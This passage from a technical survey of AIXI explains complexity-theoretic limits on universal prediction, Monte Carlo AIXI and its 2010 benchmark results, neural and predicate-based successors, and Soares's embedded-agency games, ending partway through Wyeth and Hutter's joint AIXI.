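| Fast learner | polynomial in $T$ (for fixed $d$) and in the time limit of the process | $d \log T + d \cdot 2^{K + 2\log K}$ |

For $K = 20$, the last term is about $20d$ for the slow learner and 400 million times $d$ for the fast one. The fast learner also needs a subroutine that finds a rule in the class that fits the labels seen so far.

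Voitovych and colleagues' guarantee covers every process within the time limit, so it is a worst-case result for the data points. But the learner predicts only the labels, so if the points are pseudorandom, it will learn to label them without learning to predict the next point. The guarantee also assumes that the labeling rule doesn't change in response to the learner's guesses, which excludes a world that runs a copy of the learner and reverses its answers.

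The method relies on the ease of sampling from a time-limited universal mixture, which can be done by tossing coins to write a random program and running it for a limited time. But universal prediction requires sampling only from the programs that fit the history so far, which is hard if one-way functions exist.

### If one-way functions do not exist

Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, though most cryptographers believe they do, and much of modern cryptography depends on them. A proof would also show that P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find. But P ≠ NP isn't known to imply that one-way functions exist. Hirahara and Nanashima's *A Sharp Characterization of Pessiland* says it is a long-standing open question whether they exist even if NP problems are hard on average. Russell Impagliazzo named the hypothetical world where NP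 problems are hard on average but one-way functions don't exist Pessiland.

Universal prediction would be easy in Pessiland. Impagliazzo and Levin suggested this in 1990 but left out the details. Hirahara and Nanashima (2023), in *Learning in Pessiland via Inductive Inference*, supplied them and proved that efficient universal prediction is possible on average if and only if one-way functions do not exist. (Strictly, the theorem is about functions that only have to be hard to invert for infinitely many input lengths.)

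The proof uses an easily computed function that takes a random program and returns its output in $t$ steps. Inverting this function means finding a program that would have produced the data, and if there are no one-way functions, some polynomial-time algorithm can do this for typical data. The predictor picks a random program that fits the history, runs it further, and uses the next part of its output as the prediction. The rest of the proof is Solomonoff's argument with a time limit. The mixture of all programs that run for $t$ steps dominates every world that is fast enough, so its predictions are close to the true probabilities in most rounds.

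If the world's hidden starting state has $s$ bits, the predictor needs on the order of

$$\frac{s}{\varepsilon^2 \delta}$$

observations for its predicted distribution to be within $\varepsilon$ of the true one, with probability at least $1-\delta$ in a randomly chosen round. With $s = 100$ and both tolerances at 0.1, that is about 100,000, ignoring constants. The number of observations grows in proportion to $s$, and the running time is polynomial.

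"On average" assumes that an efficient random process chose the hidden state. The predictor's running time is exponential in the state's computational depth, which is roughly how much longer its shortest description becomes if it has to run fast. A string is deep if a short program can produce it, but only after an enormous calculation. An efficient process very rarely produces such strings. The chance of a depth above $k$ is at most about $t \cdot 2^{-k}$, so the running time stays manageable in typical worlds. In the worst case, the hidden state is as deep as it is long, and the predictor is no faster than brute force.

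*On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity* (Liu and Pass, 2020) connects the same question to data compression. It proves that one-way functions exist if and only if it is mildly hard, on average over random strings, to compute the length of the shortest program that prints a string within a polynomial time limit. Efficient universal prediction is therefore possible on average if and only if this computation is easy.

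### Predictors for every world

A worst-case version needs a stronger assumption than the average-case theorem does: an efficient algorithm must be able to approximate the length of the shortest fast program for every string, rather than for most strings. Under this assumption, the predictor in *Complexity-Theoretic Universal Inductive Inference* (Hirahara and Nanashima, 2025) works for every randomised program of $s$ bits that runs for $t$ steps, however deep the program's hidden state, and the predictor takes time polynomial in $t$. The assumption would hold if NP problems were easy on average. It fails if one-way functions exist, and nobody knows whether it holds if they don't.

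The drawback is the large number of observations. For a sequence of bits and tolerances of 0.1, the limit is around $10^{11} \cdot s$ observations, ignoring constants and logarithms. A second version needs only about $1{,}000 \cdot s$, but its running time is $t$ raised to a power proportional to $1/\delta$.

Even under this assumption, the predictor would still have to take longer than the $t$ steps it allows its worlds, because the diagonal argument still applies. But its overhead would be polynomial, whereas AIXItl's is exponential.

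The same paper describes a predictor that needs no unproven assumption. It cuts the sequence into short blocks of $b$ bits and looks for a program that fits the current block rather than the entire history. To do this, it runs random programs that can read all the earlier blocks. When a program's output begins with the bits of the current block so far, the predictor uses that program's next bit. Finding such a program takes on the order of $2^b$ attempts. Since $b$ is fixed, this factor doesn't grow with the length of the world's program, whereas AIXItl's does.

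Hirahara and Nanashima proved that this method predicts the next bit, to any fixed accuracy, for every source of sequences that some polynomial-time predictor can handle. As with Vovk's predictor, one has to choose a polynomial time limit large enough for the source. The method fails on pseudorandom sequences, as every fast predictor must, and its very large constants may make it too slow in practice. But it avoids a factor of $2^l$ wherever that is possible, at least for predicting single bits to a fixed accuracy.

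### Choosing actions is harder

These results are about prediction, but an agent also has to choose actions. Suppose the world gives the agent a hard puzzle and rewards a correct solution, which the world can check quickly. The agent may know exactly how this world works and predict the consequences of any answer it considers, but it still has to find the right answer. In Pessiland, NP problems are hard on average, so a world could generate puzzles of this kind that no fast agent can solve, even though prediction is easy. Hutter's universal agent has to solve optimisation problems as well as predict, so Hirahara and Nanashima leave open whether an efficient version of it could exist in Pessiland.

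*Exploration is Harder than Prediction* (2024) proves, under a cryptographic assumption, that exploring some unknown environments takes more computation than solving the corresponding prediction problem. Practical algorithms for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards, rely heavily on prediction subroutines. In *Necessary and Sufficient Oracles*, Rohatgi and Foster (2025) ask which of these subroutines an agent needs at a minimum, since only the simplest prediction problems have provably efficient methods.

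## Monte Carlo AIXI and later implementations

An agent can avoid the exponential overhead by considering far fewer kinds of world. Monte Carlo AIXI, which Joel Veness and colleagues first described in 2009, was the first practical agent built directly on AIXI's formula. *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2010) keeps AIXI's two parts, a mixture for prediction and a search for planning. But the mixture contains small trees instead of programs, and the search samples possible futures instead of going through all of them.

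### Predicting with all the trees at once

The agent encodes each percept as a string of bits and predicts the bits one at a time. Its hypotheses are prediction suffix trees, which predict the next bit from the most recent ones. Each tree branches on the latest bit, then on the bit before it, and so on down to a leaf, which gives the probability that the next bit is 1. For example, a tree might use only the latest bit if that bit is 1, but also use the bit before it if the latest is 0. This tree has three leaves, for histories that end in 1, 00 and 10.

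The agent learns the probabilities by counting. If $a$ zeros and $b$ ones have followed the histories that lead to a leaf, the leaf gives another 1 a probability of

$$\frac{b + 1/2}{a + b + 1}$$

After four 1s and no 0s, for example, the estimated probability that the next bit is 1 is 0.9. A tree's prior weight is $2^{-\Gamma}$, where $\Gamma$ is its number of nodes, not counting leaves at the maximum depth $D$. Larger trees therefore have less weight, as longer programs do in AIXI.

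There are 26 trees of depth 3 or less and more than 200 billion of depth 6 or less. Veness and colleagues mostly used a maximum depth of 96, for which the number of trees has about $10^{28}$ digits. No computer could go through them one by one. Context tree weighting, a method from data compression that dates from 1995, calculates the mixture exactly without doing so. It keeps a single tree of depth $D$ with counts at every node, and gives each node $n$ above the maximum depth the value

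$$P_w^n = \tfrac{1}{2} P_{kt}^n + \tfrac{1}{2} P_w^{n0}\, P_w^{n1}$$

Here $P_{kt}^n$ is the probability that the counting rule gives to the bits that have followed context $n$. The nodes $n0$ and $n1$ extend this context one bit further into the past. The first term covers the trees that stop at $n$, and the second covers those that branch there. At the maximum depth, the value is $P_{kt}^n$. The value at the root is the sum over every tree.

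Suppose that $D$ is 1 and the agent has seen the bits 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, with the first bit serving only as context. Two trees each have a prior weight of 1/2. The tree that uses no context has counts of two 0s and two 1s, and gives the last four bits a probability of 3/128. The other tree keeps separate counts for each value of the previous bit. Only 0s have followed a 1 and only 1s have followed a 0, so this tree gives the same four bits a probability of 9/64. That is six times as much, so its share of the mixture rises from 1/2 to 6/7.

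A new bit changes only the nodes on one path through the tree, so an update takes about $D$ steps. Running the whole mixture takes little more time than running its deepest hypothesis. AIXItl's time per cycle is proportional to the number of policies it runs, but context tree weighting's time grows only with the logarithm of the logarithm of the number of trees. This speed doesn't contradict the results from cryptography, because a small suffix tree is too simple to generate pseudorandom bits.

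The agent uses the bits of its own actions as context but doesn't predict them. The final version also has a separate context tree for each bit of the percept, so it can treat, say, the third bit of an observation differently from the fourth.

### Planning by sampling

To plan exactly, the agent would have to consider every percept that might follow every action. In the Pac-Man game that Veness and colleagues used, a percept has 24 bits and there are four actions, so looking four cycles ahead would mean considering about $2 \times 10^{31}$ futures. The agent's search algorithm, ρUCT, simulates a few hundred or a few thousand of them instead. ρUCT adapts a method that had already worked well in programs that play Go.

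The algorithm builds a search tree whose nodes are possible histories. Each simulation has four stages:

1. Starting from the current history, the algorithm picks actions and samples percepts from the mixture until it reaches a history that is not yet in the search tree.
2. It adds this history to the tree.
3. It continues with random actions and sampled percepts until it is $m$ cycles ahead.
4. It uses the total reward to update the average at every node it passed through.

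In the first stage, the algorithm tries each action once and then picks the action $a$ with the highest value of

$$\frac{\hat{V}(ha)}{m(\beta - \alpha)} + C\sqrt{\frac{\log T(h)}{T(ha)}}$$

where $h$ is the history at that node, $\hat{V}(ha)$ is the average reward so far after taking action $a$, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the lowest and highest possible rewards in one cycle. $T(h)$ and $T(ha)$ count the visits to the history and to the action. The first term favours actions that have done well, and the second favours actions that the search has rarely tried. The constant $C$ sets the balance between them. As the number of simulations grows, the estimates converge to the values that exact planning with the same mixture would give.

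During a simulation, the agent updates its context trees with the sampled percepts as if they were real, then reverses the changes. It can therefore choose an action for the information it will bring. In practice the agent looks only a few cycles ahead, too few for much of that information to increase its reward, so Veness and colleagues also made it take random actions during training.

Planning uses most of the computing time. In Pac-Man, learning from one real percept changes about 2,600 nodes in the context trees. Choosing an action with 500 simulations of four cycles each requires 2,000 sampled percepts. These change about five million nodes, and the agent then has to reverse the changes. The time per cycle doesn't increase as the history gets longer, although the context trees use more memory.

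### Scores from 2010

Veness and colleagues tested the agent on eight small problems with known best strategies and on a version of Pac-Man, without giving it the rules of any of them. The scores are now mainly of historical interest, but they show what the agent could learn with such a restricted class of models on a workstation of the time.

In Tiger, the agent opens one of two doors and either gains 10 points for finding gold or loses 100 for finding a tiger. It can listen first, which loses it one point and correctly tells it where the tiger is 85% of the time. In Extended Tiger, the gold is worth 30 points, but the agent can hear the tiger only while sitting and must stand before it can open a door. The other problems include mazes with little or no information about the agent's position, noughts and crosses against an opponent who moves at random, and Kuhn poker, a game with three cards.

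The table lists the resources Monte Carlo AIXI needed for nearly optimal play, and its average reward per cycle over 5,000 cycles. The last column gives the average reward with a simpler planner, which compares the available actions using the same number of simulations but builds no search tree.

| Problem | Training cycles | Simulations per action | Seconds per action | Average reward | With simpler planner |
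|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-dimensional maze | 5,000 | 250 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 500 | 0.5 | 1.28 | 1.25 |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 25,000 | 10.6 | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| Extended Tiger | 50,000 | 25,000 | 12.6 | 3.97 | −0.97 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 25,000 | 500 | 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Noughts and crosses | 500,000 | 2,500 | 4.1 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 10,000 | 5,000 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
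| Kuhn poker | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

The search tree made a large difference only in Extended Tiger, where the simpler planner scored about as much as an agent that listens forever. It helped less in rock-paper-scissors, where the opponent plays at random, except that it always repeats rock after winning with it. The best strategy is to play scissors while the opponent is random, which breaks even on average, and paper whenever the opponent has just won with rock. This gives one certain win in every four rounds on average, or 0.25 per round, which the agent achieved. In Kuhn poker, the opponent played an equilibrium strategy, against which the best possible average is 1/18, or about 0.056.

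The agent did at least as well as two rivals, U-Tree and Active-LZ, on every small problem those rivals could run. U-Tree was so slow that two days of training covered only 50,000 cycles. Active-LZ could not play noughts and crosses because it goes through all possible percepts in every cycle. In a shorter paper, *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation*, Veness, Ng and colleagues (2010) compared an earlier version of the agent with published results for Active-LZ in rock-paper-scissors. Their agent played optimally within a million rounds, while Active-LZ was still short of optimal play after 100 million.

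Pac-Man was much harder, with about $10^{60}$ possible states. The agent could see only the walls next to it and any food or ghosts in a straight line from it, and it could smell food nearby. Nobody knows the best possible score for this version. The agent's score rose with both training and search effort, and it learned to avoid walls, look for food and run from ghosts. It did not learn to chase ghosts after eating a power pill, and it sometimes moved erratically in long corridors with nothing in sight.

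### What a suffix tree cannot represent

Suppose a light flashes on every fourth step, which gives the sequence 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1, ... A tree of depth 3 can predict this perfectly because the bit after three 0s is always 1, but a tree of depth 2 can't, because the bit after two 0s is 1 only half the time. If the light flashes on every thousandth step, even a depth of 96 is not enough, although a program only has to count to 1,000. In Pac-Man, each cycle takes 26 bits including the action, so 96 bits cover fewer than four cycles. This may be why the agent got lost in long corridors.

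The guarantee for the mixture depends on how well the best tree fits the world. If $\mu$ is the true environment, the expected squared error of the predictions, summed over $n$ cycles, is at most

$$\min_{\rho} \left\{ \ln \frac{1}{w_\rho} + D_{1:n}(\mu \,\|\, \rho) \right\}$$

where $\rho$ is a hypothesis in the class, $w_\rho$ is its prior weight, and $D_{1:n}(\mu\,\|\,\rho)$ measures how much worse $\rho$ predicts the first $n$ percepts than $\mu$ does. If trees of depth $D$ with fixed probabilities can represent the world, this second term grows only in proportion to $\log n$, and the average error tends to zero. If they can't, it may grow in proportion to $n$, so the average error may never shrink. The mixture then still predicts almost as well as the best suffix tree, but that tree may predict badly.

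Even a tree that fits the world is little help until the agent has seen enough data for each leaf. If the tree has a million leaves, the theorem doesn't guarantee better predictions than coin tossing for the first million bits. Veness and colleagues therefore thought it unrealistic to expect their agent to handle real images or sound.

"A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation" also argues that, in worlds with fixed rules and limited memory where no mistake is permanent, the agent's average reward approaches the best possible if its life is long enough. The paper notes that this argument is not completely rigorous, because the theorem it relies on covers only countable classes, while the counting rule in effect mixes over uncountably many probabilities.

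### Why the agent is not in its class

Context tree weighting fails the closure test even though it is hardly slower than its hypotheses. With $D = 0$ there is only one tree, and the predictor becomes the majority rule. Its adversarial sequence is 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, which takes a tree of depth 1 to generate. For larger $D$ the adversarial sequence is different, but no tree of depth $D$ can generate it, because context tree weighting would then learn to predict it.

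The complete agent uses much more computation than its hypotheses, because it samples from its model many times before each action. In Tiger, it runs 25,000 simulations of five cycles each, which means sampling 125,000 percepts. An opponent that ran a copy of the agent would have to do a search of this size for every move.

A suffix tree also can't fully represent the copy, because the copy's moves depend on counts from its entire history. The copy may act differently after two histories that end in the same $D$ bits, but a tree with fixed probabilities gives the same prediction after both. In rock-paper-scissors, the agent's 32-bit context covers about five rounds, while the copy's next move might depend on what it learned over 10,000 rounds. A suffix tree could still predict the copy well if the copy had settled into a simple routine.

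Veness and colleagues did not test this, because none of their opponents learned. The opponent in noughts and crosses moved at random, the poker opponent played a fixed strategy, and the ghosts in Pac-Man followed fixed rules. They mention an earlier study in which Jan Poland and Hutter compared AIXI with another universal learner in very small repeated games and found that the two behaved differently.

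In Pac-Man, the agent is computationally larger than both its world and its hypotheses. It updates millions of nodes for every action, whereas arcade machines could run the original game in 1980. But no suffix tree of depth 96 represents the game exactly, because whether a corridor still contains food may depend on where the agent went long ago. An agent can therefore have more than enough computing power to simulate its world and still have no hypothesis that describes it. If the agent ran inside a world larger than itself, the class would not contain that world either. Neither problem is realizable, so only the comparison with the best suffix tree still applies.

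### Richer hypotheses

*A Monte Carlo Algorithm for Universally Optimal Bayesian Sequence Prediction and Planning* (Di Franco, 2010) proposed an agent with a far richer class of models. Its hypotheses are recurrent neural networks, which carry information from one step to the next and can in principle simulate any Turing machine. The agent draws a large sample of networks, favouring those whose parameters take few bits to describe, and reweights them after every percept. To plan, it uses the networks to generate possible futures and picks the action with the highest average reward.

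Each network runs in step with the world and has to produce its prediction on time. Di Franco calls this constraint an implicit speed prior, but it works more like the fixed limit in $\xi^{tl}$, because a calculation that takes too long is useless however simple it is. Di Franco suggests sampling $2^n$ networks when each has $n$ parameters, so the computation grows exponentially with network size, and 30 parameters would already require about a billion networks. He proposed building large networks from small modules to reduce the computation, but the paper contains no experiments. Any network of a fixed size also has limited memory, so the class is universal only if the networks can grow without limit.

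Another approach keeps context tree weighting but changes the trees' inputs. In *A Direct Approximation of AIXI Using Logical State Abstractions*, Yang-Zhao, Wang and Ng (2022) replaced the most recent bits with predicates, which are yes-or-no questions about the entire history. A predicate can depend on bits from any distance back. For the light that flashes on every thousandth step, it would be enough to ask whether the last 999 bits were all 0.

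Yang-Zhao and colleagues had their agent control a simulated epidemic in a network of 1,133 people. At each step it could do nothing, or quarantine or vaccinate part of the network. Each person could be in any of 12 conditions, so the network had more than $10^{1200}$ possible states. The agent started with 1,489 predicates, such as questions about the recent infection rate, and a selection procedure kept those that helped to predict reward. The agent learned sensible strategies and did better than two older methods, but it acted optimally in at most one of the experiments. In another, it never learned that vaccinating the same people more than twice was useless, because the predicates did not contain enough information.

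The agent can consider worlds with a long memory, but only if its designers have supplied the right predicates. Its convergence guarantee likewise requires that the predicates can describe the true environment. *Dynamic Knowledge Injection for AIXI Agents* (2023) relaxes this requirement by letting an outside source, such as a human expert, supply new knowledge while the agent runs. The agent, DynamicHedgeAIXI, turns this knowledge into new candidate models, so it can start to consider a new kind of world at any time, but it depends on the outside source to supply the idea. Its guarantee compares it with the best sequence of models available to it.

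### Networks trained on random programs

Neural networks can also learn to imitate universal prediction from examples. In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) trained them on the output of randomly generated programs. Their method is based on a computable version of Solomonoff's mixture, limited to programs of at most $L$ bits and $s$ steps. This mixture is much like Hutter's time-limited mixture, except that it lacks actions.

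Calculating this mixture directly means running about $2^L$ programs, but sampling from it means running one random program for at most $s$ steps. Training uses the outputs of many such programs and adjusts the network's parameters to give each next symbol a higher probability. The mixture's own predictions have the lowest average loss, so a perfectly trained network would match them without running the programs. This requires a network that can represent the mixture and a training method that can find the right parameters, and Grau-Moya and colleagues call these assumptions unrealistic.

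One test used data generated by random suffix trees of depth 24 or less, for which context tree weighting is the optimal predictor. The largest networks matched it on sequences of 256 symbols. Large networks trained on the output of random programs also did well on other prediction tasks, and their performance improved with size, which suggests that some of what they learned is general.

If one-way functions exist, no network of moderate size can match the mixture on pseudorandom programs with secret seeds, however long it is trained. It is hard to specify in advance which programs a network will fail to imitate, because nobody chooses them.

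A trained network may take fewer steps per prediction than some of the programs that generated its training data. This is possible because a predictor has to exceed only one of the two limits on its class, length or time, and a network with millions of parameters is much longer than the programs. The code that trained the network would be a shorter description of it, but a program that used this description would have to repeat the training and would exceed the time limit. Either way, the program for the network's adversarial sequence is outside the class.

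Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, calculated what a small error in training can cost. Suppose the network's expected total loss is at most $\eta$ bits above that of Solomonoff's mixture. In a world whose shortest program has $K$ bits, the sum of its squared prediction errors is then at most of the order of

$$K + \eta \cdot 2^K$$

compared with $K$ for the exact mixture. For infinitely many worlds, some network within the error $\eta$ does this badly. With $\eta = 0.001$ and $K = 30$, the second term is about one million. The reason is that a world with a 30-bit program accounts for only about a billionth of the training data. A network could predict no better than a coin toss there for a million steps, and its average loss would rise by only 0.001 bits.

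The extra error, averaged over all worlds by their prior weights, is only of order $\eta$, so a network can score very well overall and still fail badly in a rare world. Li and Teng suggest adding training data for rare but important kinds of world. A world that runs a copy of the network would normally be extremely rare, so the network might need such data to predict its copy. But the extra data would not help against an adversary that reverses the network's guesses, because retraining would only change the sequence the adversary produces.

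In *From AGI to ASI*, a report mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to large language models. They suggest that training a huge model to predict internet text can be viewed as a resource-bounded approximation of universal prediction, and that the approximation improves with scale. Adding explicit planning would then give a general agent along the lines of AIXI. They describe the versions of AIXI with speed priors as impractical, and concede that the theory has not been the main driver of modern AI. They consider it an open question how far today's AI agents carry out the planning half of AIXI. They conclude that current methods might lead to superintelligence without any fundamental theoretical obstacle, but call the arguments for this "neither complete nor conclusive".

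## What goes wrong when AIXItl runs inside the world it models

When an agent runs inside the world it models, other parts of that world could read its memory or measure the heat of its hardware. Counting steps shows how much computing the agent needs but misses these effects. Nate Soares, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, described two games in his 2014 post *Failures of an Embodied AIXI* in which AIXItl loses reward for such reasons and a much smaller program does better.

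### A trade that depends on the agent's registers

The Precommitment game takes place in Botworld, a simulated grid in which each robot carries a simple computer that stores its program and data in numbered registers. The agent controls a robot, Rob, whose computer is large enough to run a big AIXItl. Rob starts in the left cell with cargo worth $1, and another robot, Omega, starts in the right cell with cargo worth $100. The agent's score is the total value of what robots in the left cell are carrying after five steps.

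Omega will swap its cargo for Rob's, but only if Rob has visibly committed itself to the trade. Omega can't simulate a program as large as AIXItl, so it inspects Rob's first eight registers instead. They must contain, in a fixed and simple form, a program that waits for one step, drops the cargo, and only then starts whatever program Rob wants to run next. To get the $100, Rob has to do the following:

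1. Move into Omega's cell.
2. Rewrite its registers and wait while Omega inspects them.
3. Drop its own cargo while Omega does the same.
4. Pick up Omega's cargo.
5. Return to the left cell.

A short program that goes through these steps wins, but AIXItl never does, even if the game repeats forever and Rob's registers carry over between rounds, giving AIXItl time to learn. AIXItl can affect Botworld only by writing a command such as "move right" to its output register. Its own program occupies another of the eight registers, and no command changes that register. Raising $t$ and $l$ would help AIXItl choose better among its commands but would not give it new ones. Soares points out that even an uncomputable AIXI would fail.

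AIXItl fails this game because it lacks the action it needs, and a better hypothesis would not supply it. Size has little to do with the failure, since Omega's decision rule is a machine with four states, which AIXItl could easily simulate. AIXItl could even predict the game perfectly and correctly conclude that none of its commands will make Omega trade. The game doesn't contradict Hutter's theorem about AIXItl, because that theorem compares policies that all act through the same output channel, whereas the short winning program also acts on its own registers.

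### A game in which computing gives off heat

In Soares's other game, HeatingUp, Rob can cooperate or exploit, and Omega can cooperate or defect. The table gives Rob's payoff first.

| | Omega cooperates | Omega defects |
|---|---|---|
| Rob cooperates | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |
| Rob exploits | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

To exploit, Rob has to do a long computation, which heats its hardware. Omega measures the heat and defects if and only if Rob heats up. An agent that knows this should cooperate without computing much, and earn 2 per round.

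AIXItl runs all the policies on its list before every action. With $l = 30$ and $t = 10^6$, that takes about $10^{15}$ steps, even if the highest-rated policy simply cooperates. Omega detects the heat from this computation and defects, so AIXItl earns 1. Doubling $t$ or adding one bit to $l$ roughly doubles the computation, so raising either limit only produces more heat.

Suppose Omega tolerates the heat of a million steps but not of $10^{15}$. Any one of AIXItl's policies could then run on its own without provoking Omega, and the policy "always cooperate" would earn 2 per round. AIXItl may even follow this policy, but it earns only 1 because it also runs all the others. In earlier examples, the factor of $2^l$ made AIXItl impractically slow. Here it also reduces the reward, because the world reacts to the computation itself. The diagonal argument requires a predictor to be slower than the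 worlds it learns, but only slightly, and an agent that needed that little extra computation beyond its policies' own could stay below Omega's threshold.

Experience doesn't correct the problem, because AIXItl never observes what would happen if it computed less. It is hot in every round, so it earns 1 whatever it does, and it can learn to predict this correctly.

Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, gives a version without an opponent. An agent can take one prize from a box, or crack the box open and take all ten. Cracking it requires reversing a hash, which takes vastly more computation than producing one. If a thermometer in the box detects too much heat, the box destroys the prizes. Soares uses the example to criticize Shane Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, which adds up an agent's rewards in all computable environments and gives simpler environments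 more weight. Those environments respond only to the agent's actions, so none of them can represent a box that responds to how much computing went into an action.

The same report argues that a predictor limited to programs of length $l$ and time $t$ must give zero probability to its own existence, because the predictor itself takes more than $t$ steps per turn. Soares names AIXItl as an example, but the argument applies to the time-limited mixture $\xi^{tl}$ instead.

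### Are the games fair?

Soares grants that one can always construct a game to punish a particular agent, but he argues that these games don't single out AIXItl. Omega would trade with any robot whose registers were in order and cooperate with any robot that stayed cool.

Another objection is that AIXItl's definition places it outside its world, so nobody should expect it to work inside. If AIXItl were outside Botworld and had to write Rob's program, it could write one that wins the Precommitment game. Soares agrees, but replies that any agent people build will be part of the world. He is arguing against the idea that building a general AI is just a matter of finding better and better approximations of AIXI.

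One commenter on the post blamed the component that translates AIXItl's output into actions. Any robot that runs AIXItl needs such a component, and a bad one can make any program fail. If Rob could not move right, for instance, no program could win the Precommitment game, however intelligent it was. On this view, one could connect the output to the registers and still call the agent AIXItl. Soares answered that such an agent might overwrite itself in the first step. After that it need not follow AIXItl's algorithm, so the theorems about AIXItl would no longer apply.

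Another commenter proposed a way around this, in which AIXItl outputs an entire program for Rob, written in a language whose programs always finish. The robot would save a backup of AIXItl, run the program and then restore the backup. AIXItl could then learn to choose a program that satisfies Omega. This might also help in HeatingUp, where AIXItl could choose a small program that cooperates for a thousand rounds while AIXItl itself does no computing. But during those rounds Rob would be only as capable as the small program. The commenter also conceded that AIXItl would have no control over the backup and would not understand that it could itself die. AIXItl would still fail if Omega required the registers holding the backup to be empty.

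People might do no better in these games. They can't turn their brains into a fixed list of commands or use willpower to stop them giving off heat, though a third commenter suggested an ice bath or anaesthetic for the heat. Soares did not consider human failure a reason to accept the same failure in an ideal agent.

HeatingUp also depends on how Omega interprets the heat. Suppose Rob is always hot but cooperates 60% of the time. If Omega cooperates, it earns an average of 1.2 per round, more than the 1 it gets by defecting, and Rob earns 2.4, more than a robot that stays cool and always cooperates. An Omega that cared only about its own payoff would therefore ignore the heat, which in AIXItl's case reveals nothing about its choice. Soares replied that his Omega is openly committed to defecting against a hot opponent. The problem doesn't arise for his box with a thermometer, because the box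 has no payoff.

A reader of *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World Models* (So8res, 2015), Soares's post announcing the report on the forum LessWrong, asked why the agent could not have heat sensors and learn which of its actions make it hot. Soares answered that AIXItl "cannot consider limiting computation for a few timesteps". In *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, Wyeth (2025) returns to this point and calls the example "not very good". He argues that an approximation of AIXI that controls which computations run on its hardware would learn their effects on the world, and that the game is somewhat unfair to one that lacks this control.

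AIXItl lacks this control because Hutter's algorithm always runs every policy. Other bounded agents could have it. Monte Carlo AIXI, for example, could choose how many simulations to run for its next move as part of its current action. HeatingUp is therefore a stronger objection to AIXItl than to bounded agents in general.

### Can the agent learn that it has a body?

Commenters on the 2014 post also disagreed about whether AIXI could ever learn that part of its world is running it. Its hypothesis class includes worlds in which its commands stop having any effect and a successor program controls the robot from then on. Such a world could represent the result of rewriting the robot's code. Because AIXI is uncomputable, its successor can only be an approximation of it. AIXItl's successor could be an exact copy, but no policy could run the copy in $t$ steps. These worlds would also have to become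 probable before the agent had ever seen its code change in order to help it foresee the effects of the first change.

By default, AIXI and AIXItl assume they will keep choosing their own actions. One comment said that AIXItl would not pay a penny to stop a cosmic ray from damaging its code. Wyeth therefore suggests a harder version of HeatingUp, in which overheating makes the hardware carry out actions the agent did not choose. He credits Samuel Alexander with a simpler example, a robot that cleans up after a nuclear accident. Radiation in some rooms flips bits in the robot's memory and makes it misbehave. AIXI plans its future actions but doesn't predict them, so it would keep going back into those rooms, planning to behave properly each time.

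Wyeth and Hutter devised a variant of AIXI, called hardened AIXI, that recalculates at every step which actions it intended in the past. It can then treat the corruption of its actions as something the environment does. A more direct approach is to make the agent predict its own actions the same way it predicts its percepts.

### Joint AIXI

This is what joint AIXI does, the agent in Wyeth and Hutter's paper on embeddedness failures. It uses Solomonoff's mixture $\xi_U$ for the entire history $a_1 e_1 a_2 e_2 \ldots$, as if a single program had produced the actions and the percepts together. After a history $h$ and an action $a_t$, its prediction for the next percept is

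$$\xi_U(e_t \mid h\,a_t) = \sum_i \frac{w_i\,\nu_i(h\,a_t)}{\xi_U(h\,a_t)}\;\nu_i(e_t \mid h\,a_t)$$

where $\nu_i$ is a hypothesis and $w_i$ its prior weight. The fraction is the hypothesis's current weight. Joint AIXI chooses the actions with the highest expected reward according to these predictions.

A hypothesis's current weight depends on how well it predicted the agent's actions, including the one the agent is considering. Suppose the agent plays against a copy of itself and has two equally likely hypotheses: each player cooperates with probability 0.9, or each cooperates with probability 0.1. When the agent considers cooperating, the weight of the first hypothesis rises from 0.5 to 0.9, and the probability that the copy cooperates rises from 0.5 to 0.82. Joint AIXI thus treats its own choice as evidence about the world, an approach known as evidential decision theory.

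Joint AIXI loses the usual guarantee that its predictions converge, because the history includes actions that are harder to compute than any of its hypotheses. Wyeth and Hutter therefore analysed the worst case, as if an adversary had picked the actions.

### How joint AIXI can fail to learn an echo

The test environment returns each action, 0 or 1, as the reward, so an agent only has to learn that 1 gives a higher reward than 0. The proof that joint AIXI's predictions can fail here comes from *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, 2011), which asks whether Solomonoff's mixture can learn a pattern that covers only part of a sequence. Its practical example is character recognition, where the images may follow no computable pattern even though a simple rule connects each image to its label.

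Lattimore and colleagues studied sequences in which the odd bits are arbitrary and each even bit repeats the bit before it. They proved that, for some choices of the odd bits, the mixture's probability for the repeated bit does not converge to 1. Wyeth and Hutter's environment has this structure, with actions as the odd bits and rewards as the even bits.

Solomonoff's mixture allows for three continuations: a 0, a 1 or no further bits, because some programs stop or get stuck in a loop. Lattimore and colleagues also proved that the probability of the wrong bit becomes negligible compared with that of the right one. In these cases, the missing probability must therefore go to the sequence ending, and this keeps recurring however long the echo continues.

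If joint AIXI's predictor gives infinitely many of the echoes a probability of at most 0.9, then after 100 of these echoes the product of its predictions is at most $0.9^{100}$, or about 0.00003, and it continues to fall towards zero. The product for AIXI's own mixture never falls below the prior weight of the echo environment, so joint AIXI's predictor doesn't dominate AIXI's mixture.

Normalisation repairs this by dividing each probability by the total for all symbols that could come next:

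$$\hat{\xi}_U(x \mid h) = \frac{\xi_U(x \mid h)}{\sum_{x'} \xi_U(x' \mid h)}$$

If the right bit has probability 0.6, the wrong bit 0.001 and the end of the sequence 0.399, normalisation raises the right bit's probability to 0.998.

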